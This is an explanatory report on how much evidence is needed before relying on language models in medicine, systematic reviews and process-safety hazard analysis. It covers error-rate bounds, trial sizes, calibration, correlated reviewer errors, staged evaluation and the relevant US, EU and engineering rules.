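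Direct evidence on how drafts affect engineers is scarce, and the nearest studies come from other kinds of work. According to Siddique, a field experiment with 758 consultants found that AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. *Exploring Creativity in Human-Human-LLM Collaborative Software Design* (2026) reports software designers anchoring on the first solution they saw. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) cites studies in which language models increased the number of ideas but often made them less diverse. A HAZOP team with a longer list of similar hazards might feel more thorough while considering fewer kinds of hazard.

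Other results support using a language model to prompt a human team's thinking. Diemert and Weber found that even ChatGPT's wrong explanations made them think critically and often led them to insights that weren't in its replies. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), AI assistance sometimes improved teams' ideas about harms and remedies, though the teams were considering the effects of AI products. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a study by Xu in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed, in work that included electric scooters and car seats.

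If a model finds a few failures that analysts missed, it can add something to their work, but this doesn't show what its draft would have stopped them from noticing. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning some teams to see the draft first and others to see it last, then comparing the hazards each group adds. A team that knows its own plant may well do better than Siddique assumes, because its members have information that the draft lacks. But the health workers in Kano had met their patients, and that hardly helped them reject bad suggestions.

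### Vendors' claims and the lack of field studies

Vendors are much more confident than researchers. Siddique reports that some tool vendors and consultants claim to cut certification work by 60 to 80%. Kenexis promises better quality and less time in the title of *Improving HAZOP Quality and Decreasing Time Using Large Language Models*. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a more modest tool, which suggests questions for the chair of a HAZOP meeting and fills in part of the table beforehand using past HAZOPs and incident records. Those records might supply some of the right-hand column in the cooling-line example, but the article doesn't test whether teams find more hazards with the tool.

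Language models can plausibly save time on a first draft. Liang and Sin's system writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, but someone still has to check them. If the rows were no better than the scenarios in Lee and colleagues' study, between 126 and 162 of the 200 would be invalid. At three minutes a row, checking would take ten hours. A vendor that counts only the time to produce the worksheet will therefore exaggerate the time saved.

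The peer-reviewed comparisons by Diemert and Weber and by Lee and colleagues tested models on a written description and a drawing, not in a working plant. There appears to be no published field study that randomly gave engineering teams a model during real projects, as was done with clinical officers in Nairobi. None of the studies described here measured whether using a model changed the number of accidents. A study that measured accidents would need to follow many plants for a long time, since a flaw like the one at Williams can stay hidden for years.

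## How many tests would show that serious errors are rare?

Accidents are too rare to measure in a short study, so hospitals and industrial plants would like to use tests to estimate how often a model makes a serious error, meaning one that could injure someone. But a test of 500 cases will probably turn up no serious errors whether the true rate is one in ten thousand or one in a million.

### What a clean test establishes

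A model that gets 450 of 500 questions right scores 90%, but it would score slightly differently on another 500 questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the score:

$$\bar{s} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the score and $n$ is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the margin is about 2.6 points either way. Halving that margin would take 2,000 questions.

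This formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero, as if 500 cases without an error had proved the model perfect. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that several ordinary intervals also shrink to zero width in this situation.

A better approach is to ask which error rates would have been likely to show up. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

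$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians have had bounds of this kind since 1934, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026). *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) describes how emergency medicine adopted the approximation under the name "rule of three".

| Cases without a serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
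| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A model that made no serious errors in 500 test cases could still make up to six a day in a chain of clinics with 1,000 visits a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 cases are too few to show that. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 cases.

If a test of n cases turns up one serious error instead of none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

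### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the cases are independent and come from actual use, the model stays the same, and somebody recognises every serious error. In practice any of these conditions can fail, which usually makes the model look safer than it is.

Test questions often come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. Miller found that on one reading test the true standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave. At that ratio, the margin of error on a score of 90% would be about 8 points rather than 2.6. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on grouped questions, and only one that explicitly modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size.

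Grouping also weakens the bound on rare errors. If a test has ten questions about each of 50 patients, and a model that misunderstands a patient gets all ten wrong, the test has 50 independent cases, not 500, and the bound is 6%. Literature reviews have the same problem on a larger scale. The automated review system otto-SR screened 146,276 citations, but for only 12 reviews. Even if a system reached the right conclusion in all 12, its rate of wrong conclusions could be as high as 22%.

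A test can also contain the wrong mix of patients. Suppose a model makes a serious error with 5% of dialysis patients and never with anyone else. A test of 500 ordinary patients might include one person on dialysis and would probably find no serious errors. On a kidney ward where half the patients are on dialysis, the serious error rate would be 2.5%, four times the bound.

Changes to the model are harder to avoid, because a provider may replace it within months. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, say that testers must start again after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the old results. They add that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed. The software has no known defects at the end in either case, but it probably has more undiscovered ones in the second.

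Testing many versions of a model also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions, each with a true serious error rate of 1 in 10,000. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through 30,000 cases without a serious error, even though it is no safer than the others.

Finally, the people checking the answers may miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, the bound for 500 clean cases doubles to 1.2%. Researchers can measure how many errors checkers miss by planting some. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, planted 95 in written solutions and had a language model look for them. Reading each solution as a whole, the model caught 83% of them, but only 20 of the 32 that were unstated assumptions. But planted errors can't show how often people overlook a hazard that nobody has thought of.

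### Errors of a new kind

Developers usually repair the errors they find, so they worry most about the kinds they haven't seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next case will contain a new type of failure. The tester can check the bound after every case and stop as soon as it is low enough. Checking an ordinary 95% interval repeatedly would invalidate its guarantee, because the tester could keep going until chance produced a low enough bound.

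The method was tested on records of about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, with failures sorted into 538 types. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%, assuming every failure was labelled correctly. Using a model to label most of the sessions cut the number that needed a reliable label to 896 but raised the total to 8,943.

That is a lot of testing to meet a lenient target. A clinic would be unlikely to accept a one-in-ten chance that the next patient would experience a kind of failure nobody had seen before, although many of these failures might be harmless.

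### How many patients a trial needs

A trial needs more cases than a simple test because it has to compare two rates, each of which varies by chance. Researchers usually choose a size that gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of patients in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

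Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of bad outcomes without and with the model. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first three rows of the table start from 2.0%, about the failure rate in the Kenyan trial.

| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
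| 2.0% | 1.8% | 73,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 471,000 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small benefit takes very many patients. A cheap tool that prevented one in ten bad outcomes would be worthwhile, but showing this would take 146,000 patients in total.

These figures are for trials that randomise individual patients. If a trial randomises clinicians instead, each additional patient adds less information, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The required number of patients is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ (rho) measures that similarity. With 94 patients per clinician, the average in Kenya, and an illustrative $\rho$ of only 0.01, a trial that needed 10,800 patients would need nearly 21,000.

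### What safety engineers ask of other equipment

Safety engineers have long had to make claims about rare failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown that stops an overheating reactor, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level specifies a range for the chance that a function fails when needed, if it rarely has to act, or for the chance of a dangerous failure per hour, if it acts often or continuously.

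An annex to the standard lists how much failure-free experience would support each level for existing software. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the figures, shown here for 95% confidence:

| Level | Chance of failure per use | Failure-free uses needed | Chance of dangerous failure per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
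| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

The numbers of uses come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each band. By this count, 500 clean cases would be enough for the lowest level, SIL 1, but far too few for the next. Those cases alone wouldn't qualify a language model for SIL 1, because a model's advice isn't a safety function in this sense and the annex has further conditions. The table is mainly useful for comparison with what engineers expect of an automatic shutdown.

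Even this approach becomes impossible for the highest reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

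They also tested a shortcut, extrapolating from how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system had one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. Language models that give advice are a bit like this, since a computer could run 30,000 cases overnight. But, as Butler and Finelli note, someone has to check whether each answer is correct. At ten minutes a case, 30,000 cases would take an expert 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time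 work.

Testing could therefore support a claim of one serious error in 1,000 cases, or one in 10,000 with a great deal of money. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A stronger claim needs other grounds, such as an argument from the system's design. Such grounds are hard to find for a language model, because nobody can read its billions of learned numbers the way an engineer reads the calculation for a relief valve.

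Daniels and Tudor would reject failure rates for most software. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles leap days starts on 1 March 2016, runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and fails on 29 February 2020. A language model could likewise give sound advice about a drug for years and become dangerous on the day a regulator withdraws the drug. This is a good reason to doubt that past results will hold indefinitely, but a measured error rate is still informative while the questions and the medical facts stay much the same.

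### When errors differ in cost

So far the calculations have counted only serious errors, but most benchmarks report average accuracy, which counts every error equally. Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same 1,000 cases:

| | Correct | Minor errors | Serious errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 950 | 45 | 5 | 45 + 500 = 545 |
| Model B | 900 | 99 | 1 | 99 + 100 = 199 |

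A minor error, such as an unnecessary blood test, counts as 1 unit of harm, and a serious one, such as a missed heart attack, counts as 100. Model A is more accurate but causes nearly three times as much harm. Reasonable people would choose different weights, but A causes more harm whenever a serious error is more than 13.5 times as bad as a minor one.

The test is also much better at measuring accuracy than harm, so a leaderboard can rank models reliably by accuracy even when it can't rank them by how often they make serious errors. A gap of 50 correct answers in 1,000 is far too large to be chance. But if both models were equally likely to make serious errors, chance alone would split six of them five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. The hospital would need about 2,900 cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between serious-error rates of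 0.5% and 0.1%.

Testers can save effort by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur. If 1% of patients have a heart attack, a random sample of 25,000 patients will contain about 250 heart attacks. A tester could instead collect 250 heart attacks directly. If the model misses none, it misses at most 1.2% of heart attacks, which is 0.012% of all patients. Li and colleagues' method allows this as long as the tester knows how the mix of cases differs from actual use. Selecting cases this way works only for dangers that the tester already knows about.

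### Calibration and abstention

A model would be safer if it declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, and the simplest way to decide when it should decline is to use its stated confidence. But Phan and colleagues found large gaps between stated confidence and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam. Such a gap is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and taking the root mean square of the differences between confidence and accuracy in each group. GPT-4o's gap was 89 points, so its stated confidence must typically have been around 90%, although almost all its answers were wrong. Newer models may be much better calibrated.

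A clinician can use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check only if that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 84% of the time and always states 84% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on right and wrong answers.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested several ways of filtering answers in 2026, using 185 questions from the part of Humanity's Last Exam that the HLE-Verified project had checked. A model with web access answered all of them. Their own system then rewrote each answer as a series of small steps, had other models check every step, and withheld the answer if any step failed. They compared this with two simpler filters that used a model's overall judgement:

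| Filter | Answers kept | Correct (%) | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 185 | 83.8 | 30 |
| A model told to abstain if uncertain | 148 | 90.5 | 14 |
| The 105 answers with the highest confidence scores | 105 | 92.4 or 93.3, depending on the model | 8 or 7 |
| Step-by-step checking | 105 | 91.4 | 9 |

Filtering clearly helped, and simple confidence scores did about as well as the elaborate system. But each filter also discarded correct answers. Of the 80 answers that the step-by-step system withheld, 58 were correct. The model told to abstain if uncertain did so on only 20% of the questions, so asking for caution in the prompt may produce little of it.

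Whether 91% accuracy is good enough depends on the costs of a wrong answer and of asking an expert. If, for illustration, these are 100 units and 5 units, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%. According to the answer key, 8.6% of the answers that passed the step-by-step check were wrong, so an expert should still review all of them. The results also provide little evidence about medicine or engineering, because 73 of the 105 answers kept were in mathematics, three were in biology or medicine, and only one was in engineering, which was marked wrong.

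### Why a reviewer may add less safety than expected

Suppose that a model makes a serious error in 1% of cases, and that a doctor working alone would too. It's tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that the doctor and the model together will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But the rate at which an error gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model errs}) \times P(\text{doctor accepts the error} \mid \text{model errs})$$

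The second factor is the doctor's failure rate on the cases that the model got wrong, which may be much higher than 1%. Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, and that the doctor and the model each err in 10% of those and never in the others. Each is then wrong in 1% of all cases. Even if the doctor never sees the model's answer, both are wrong in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases, ten times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying their overall error rates.

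Seeing the model's answer can make this worse. If the model's mistakes are convincing enough that the doctor accepts half of them, serious errors get through in 0.5% of cases. This is plausible, because the health workers in Kano accepted bad suggestions nearly as often as good ones.

Software engineers have seen the same problem with programs. Butler and Finelli discuss a scheme in which separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance, presumably because different programmers find the same things difficult.

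The checkers in *Theoria* also give a small hint that errors are not independent. Of the 30 wrong answers, the step-by-step system and the two confidence filters each let through seven or eight. If their errors were independent, about 0.5 wrong answers would be expected to get past all three, but two did. Saldivar and Slivinski rightly emphasise that most errors were caught by at least one method, which is a useful result. Two cases are too few to prove that the checkers' errors are related, and the answer key may be at fault, but they are still a reason not to multiply the three error rates.

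A long test without joint failures also does not prove that two versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely still show no joint failure.

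A hospital can avoid the assumption by measuring the second factor directly. It could run the model on 10,000 past cases, collect the serious errors, and show them to doctors mixed in with correct answers. If there were 100 errors and the doctors accepted 10, the model would make a serious error that a doctor then accepts in about 0.1% of cases. The 95% interval for the doctors' acceptance rate would still be roughly 5 to 18%. Errors should be about as rare in the experiment as they are in use, because a doctor who expects one answer in five to be wrong will read more carefully than one who has just seen 99 good answers in a row.

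## What evidence should come before reliance, and who requires it?

There is no point in measuring how many of a model's errors doctors accept, or in randomising thousands of patients, if the model can't make sense of the hospital's own records. A sensible hospital starts with checks that are cheap and put nobody at risk, and goes on only if the model passes them. McKinney and colleagues describe frameworks of this kind, which begin with past cases, move on to silent use with live ones, and end with a randomised comparison against routine care. A fuller order would look like this:

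| Stage | Claim it can support | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the use and its assumptions | The hospital knows what would count as success | Nobody can say who will act on the output, or which errors are serious |
| 2. Test on local cases | The tool does well on this hospital's past patients | Too many serious errors, or much worse results for one group |
| 3. Silent trial | It also does well on live cases | A large drop from stage 2, late answers, or too many alarms |
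| 4. Supervised use | Staff can use it and reject its bad advice | Staff accept most wrong advice, or stop opening the tool |
| 5. Controlled comparison on outcomes | Using it improves results | Harm, or a benefit too small to matter |
| 6. Monitoring after release | Nothing has become noticeably worse | A change beyond a limit set in advance, or an unexplained serious error |

### Working through the stages

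A plan to "help doctors with diagnosis" is too vague for any result to refute. A hospital treating the breathless 79-year-old might instead write: "After examining a patient, and before the test results arrive, the emergency doctor sees up to three possible causes that aren't in the notes." This wording makes it clear that the plan assumes the doctor has typed in the swollen ankles, has time to read the list, and is willing to order a test because of it. Before seeing any results, the hospital should also decide how many serious errors it would tolerate.

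For the second stage, the hospital should use consecutive past patients, because a hand-picked set tends to contain textbook cases. McKinney and colleagues also warn against leaving later information in the records. If the notes show that the woman received antibiotics, a model can guess an infection from that alone. Local tests matter because tools can pass their developers' tests and fail elsewhere. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alarm, which was not a language model, missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients despite strong internal results. A hospital could have discovered this by testing the alarm on old records.

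In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while the treating staff can't see its output. Live records can't contain information from the future, and they arrive with blank fields and delays that a cleaned test set lacks. The trial therefore shows how many alarms a ward would get per shift and whether the advice would come in time, but not whether anyone would follow it. The hospital also needs a rule for when to tell the treating staff about a warning, since the people running the trial might see a correct one about a patient in danger.

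Supervised use is the first stage that tests an outcome assumption. A few clinicians see the model's advice, and a senior colleague checks each case before anyone acts on the advice. Practice cases with planted errors can show how often these clinicians accept wrong advice.

Only a controlled comparison can separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed in the same months. The project should end if the comparison shows that the tool does harm, or if even the favourable end of the confidence interval is too small a benefit to justify the cost. After release, the hospital should have clinicians review a random sample of outputs, because complaints are a poor guide to how often the tool is wrong, as the few error reports in Kano suggest.

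The same order works for literature reviews and hazard analysis, and their silent trials are easier to run. A review team can screen the same search results as a tool, without seeing its output, and compare the two lists at the end. A HAZOP team can do the same with a model given the same drawings. The fifth stage is harder. Counting accidents would take decades, so a realistic engineering trial would randomise teams to work with or without the model and count the hazards that independent experts confirm. Such a trial could show that teams with the model find more hazards, but not that their plants have fewer accidents.

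### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

A hospital can't check a benchmark's assumptions if the designers never wrote them down. Raman and colleagues propose that designers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form with factual questions about the test. The questions cover who wrote the examples, whether the examples contain all the information needed, whether the test uses one message or a conversation, whether it treats the model's answer as the final decision, and what outcome it measures.

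The designers fill in the card once. Anyone considering a particular use then adds a column stating whether each answer holds for that use. For the study in which members of the public consulted chatbots, the card records that experienced physicians wrote the scenarios and that each contained enough information to answer. The added column notes that real patients write their own messages and may leave things out. The card also records that the model's answer counts as the decision, which does not hold for real patients because they decide for themselves.

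If the runaway-car benchmark from the engineering section had a card, its designers would have to write on it that every case states the malfunction. A company that wants help finding malfunctions would then see at once that the score doesn't apply.

In the next step, staged evaluation, the hospital compares the card with its intended use, collects data on the task assumptions that look doubtful, and measures how far performance falls when it drops each assumption. If the fall is large, it improves the model and tests again. It then ranks the outcome assumptions by importance, looks for existing evidence, and runs behavioural studies or randomised trials on the important ones that remain untested. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that hospitals don't all repeat the same work.

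They argue that the work is limited because testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from actual use. A few samples can reveal a common problem, such as patients leaving out symptoms. But 50 conversations have a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of patients, and that group may be the one in danger. They also write that hospitals can "safely deploy" once the remaining gap is small enough. This is too optimistic, because a small average gap can hide rare serious errors and the procedure has no monitoring stage. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards improve decisions.

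### Measuring what people gain

Mondal and Bhardwaj would judge a system by its utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to achieve a goal because of using the system:

$$\mathbf{U} = \mathbf{C}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}$$

Here $\mathbf{C}$ is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a clinician's decisions and how well the clinician works without help. The "before" value can be the person's ability before they first used the system, to show whether they have learned or lost something over months. It can also be their unaided ability at the time of the test, to show how much the system helps in the moment. A junior doctor might diagnose better with a model but, a year later, do worse without it than before they started using it.

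Their framework has four steps: list the people affected and their goals, choose measurements that reflect those goals, predict how the system might change people's abilities, and measure the change separately for each group. They illustrate it with invented figures for a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that engineers finish tasks 32% faster, which would justify buying it under the usual evaluation. Measured by group, its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. A hospital could easily miss similar differences by averaging results for specialists and trainees.

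If a clinic introduces a model and a training course in the same month, the formula counts any gain from the course as a gain from the model. Mondal and Bhardwaj do propose comparing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. A clinic would need such a comparison before claiming a benefit.

They suggest saving money by simulating users with language models calibrated against real data. They consider the danger of circular testing the strongest objection to their proposal, and would not use simulations to certify a system. The chatbot study gives good reason for that rule, because its simulated patients did far better than real people.

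### Cost, delay and models that change

Mondal and Bhardwaj answer the complaint about the cost of testing by comparing that cost with the cost of the harms testing prevents. Their comparison leaves out the people who would have benefited from an earlier release. The Nairobi trial's best estimate is that AI Consult prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, a year's delay in clinics with a combined 1,000 visits a day would mean about 1,800 avoidable failures. If AI Consult instead causes one more failure per 1,000, which the trial couldn't rule out, the same delay would prevent 365.

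A clinic chain can often test a tool without delaying its rollout. It will rarely install the tool at every clinic on the same day, so it can randomly choose which clinics go first and compare them with those still waiting. This costs little more than an ordinary rollout, but the comparison still needs enough patients to detect the effect.

Delay also makes evidence outdated. McKinney and colleagues recommend testing a fixed version of a model, but the provider may have replaced that version by the time a long trial ends. The Nairobi trial's estimate, for example, applies to GPT-4o. Trials could instead allow updates under rules fixed at the start and report results for each version.

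Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for moving much of the testing to after release, because a pre-release study tests one version, frozen months before launch. (Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to device makers.) Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it, and may not reveal whether the model, the clinician or the workflow was at fault. Monitoring is good at catching a sudden change in a model's answers but much worse at showing that a tool does no good, because most patients recover anyway and there is no control group.

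### Uses that need less evidence

Few of these stages are worth doing when a mistake is harmless and easy to undo. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) sort medical uses into four levels: giving general information, reorganising or summarising records, advising on a patient, and planning actions under supervision. For general information, they would mainly check accuracy, completeness and readability. For advice, they would also check whether the model abstains when it should and whether its confidence is justified. Mondal and Bhardwaj likewise consider ordinary benchmarks useful for low-stakes work and for tracking progress.

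This is reasonable, but whether a use is reversible can depend on a small detail. A screening tool that only changes the order in which reviewers read abstracts does little harm when it is wrong, because they still read everything. If the reviewers stop after the first 3,000, its ranking determines which trials they never see. A list of extra questions for the chair of a HAZOP meeting is also low-risk, as long as the team has already finished its own list.

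A conversation can become riskier as it goes on. Someone may ask a chatbot what angina is, then describe their own chest pain, then ask whether to wait until morning to seek care. Evidence that the chatbot explains angina well would not justify relying on its answer to the last question.

### What American and European medicine require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. An act of Congress from 2016 excludes clinical decision support from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. That exclusion is law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document, sets out how the agency reads the criteria, and guidance doesn't bind companies as law does. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, summarise them roughly as follows:

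1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

Software that lists possible causes of the woman's breathlessness, with reasons, might meet all four criteria if the doctor has time to consider them. A sepsis alarm would be a device because it gives a specific, urgent warning. Urgency alone can change how the FDA treats a program. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on a program that estimates future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it actively oversees the same program as a device if the program predicts an event within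 24 hours.

FDA has loosened its rule on software that gives a single answer. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list. FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But doctors are often still trying to find out whether a diagnosis such as pneumonia is the only reasonable one.

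The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a maker doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the advice and reject what is wrong. FDA does recommend that makers describe their data and validation results in plain language, and it considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. The reasons a language model displays may not help doctors much with this review. McKinney and colleagues describe a study in which inserting errors into a model's written reasoning often left its answer unchanged, so in those cases the answer didn't depend on the altered steps. A doctor can still check whether the stated reasons are medically sound.

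When software counts as a device, its maker may have to show the FDA evidence before selling it. How much evidence generative AI needs is still undecided. In August 2026 the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper suggests judging risk by how independently a function acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. According to Innolitics' article, advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even if both are offered only as information, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the risk.

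The proposed sequence of evidence resembles the one above. Makers would first run benchmarks on the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. They would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways: past patient data, silent use, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, or a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A product could therefore reach patients without anyone having measured whether it improves their health.

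FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, where companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, with an AI voice as the therapist. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part view of risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

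The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which is binding law, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in at least the second-lowest risk class, so an independent body has to assess it and the maker needs a clinical evaluation. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. These systems include AI in medical devices that need independent assessment and, under a separate list, systems that triage emergency patients. An amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The device rules apply in the meantime.

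Research standards are voluntary, although McKinney and colleagues note that many journals now require reporting checklists. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies of AI decision support in live care, which correspond to the supervised stage. Researchers who follow it report who used the system, whether they followed its advice, and what changed during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials, including the version tested, how people used the output, and an analysis of errors. Both govern only what researchers report, so a trial that is far too small can still meet every item.

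### What reviewers have to show

No law sets a standard of evidence for using a model in a systematic review. The main guidance is Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Cochrane endorsed it in a 2025 joint position statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, three other organisations that support systematic reviews. Under the statement, review authors remain responsible for the review. They may use AI if it doesn't undermine the quality of their methods, and should report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement.

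RAISE is generally voluntary for reviewers, but organisations that publish reviews can enforce it through their editors. It asks authors to justify using a tool for their particular review, which is a high standard if they take it literally. Someone who wanted to use otto-SR for a review of heart drugs could cite only its developers' results. A silent run on a sample of the review's own abstracts would be better evidence and might take a few days.

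### What engineers have to show

At many chemical plants, US federal workplace-safety rules already require a team to analyze the hazards of processes that involve enough of certain dangerous chemicals. The team must include an employee who knows the process and someone who knows the analysis method, and it must update the analysis at least every five years. The rules predate language models and don't forbid using one, but a worksheet written by a model alone would not meet them.

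Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has stated that existing health and safety law covers AI. It expects employers to assess the risks of AI uses that affect safety and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. The statement only explains how the regulator applies the underlying legal duty.

Functional-safety standards deal with software tools more directly. They are voluntary, though regulators and contracts often call for compliance. IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the damage their faults could do. Under the car standard ISO 26262, a company assesses whether a tool's malfunction could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and how likely somebody is to notice the malfunction. If a malfunction could do either and would probably go unnoticed, the company has to qualify the tool, for example by validating it or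 showing a good record of past use.

A language model that drafts a hazard analysis could miss a hazard. But a company that is confident its engineers would catch the mistake can put the model in the lowest class, which needs no qualification. This exemption rests on the same untested assumption as FDA's fourth criterion. Given Siddique's doubts about engineers who read a draft first, a company should plant omissions in drafts and measure how many its engineers find before claiming that they would catch the model's mistakes.

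If the company has to qualify the model, it can test whether the model finds known hazards, gives the same answers when the test is repeated, and avoids inventing safeguards. However, it can't validate the whole list of hazards without a complete answer key.

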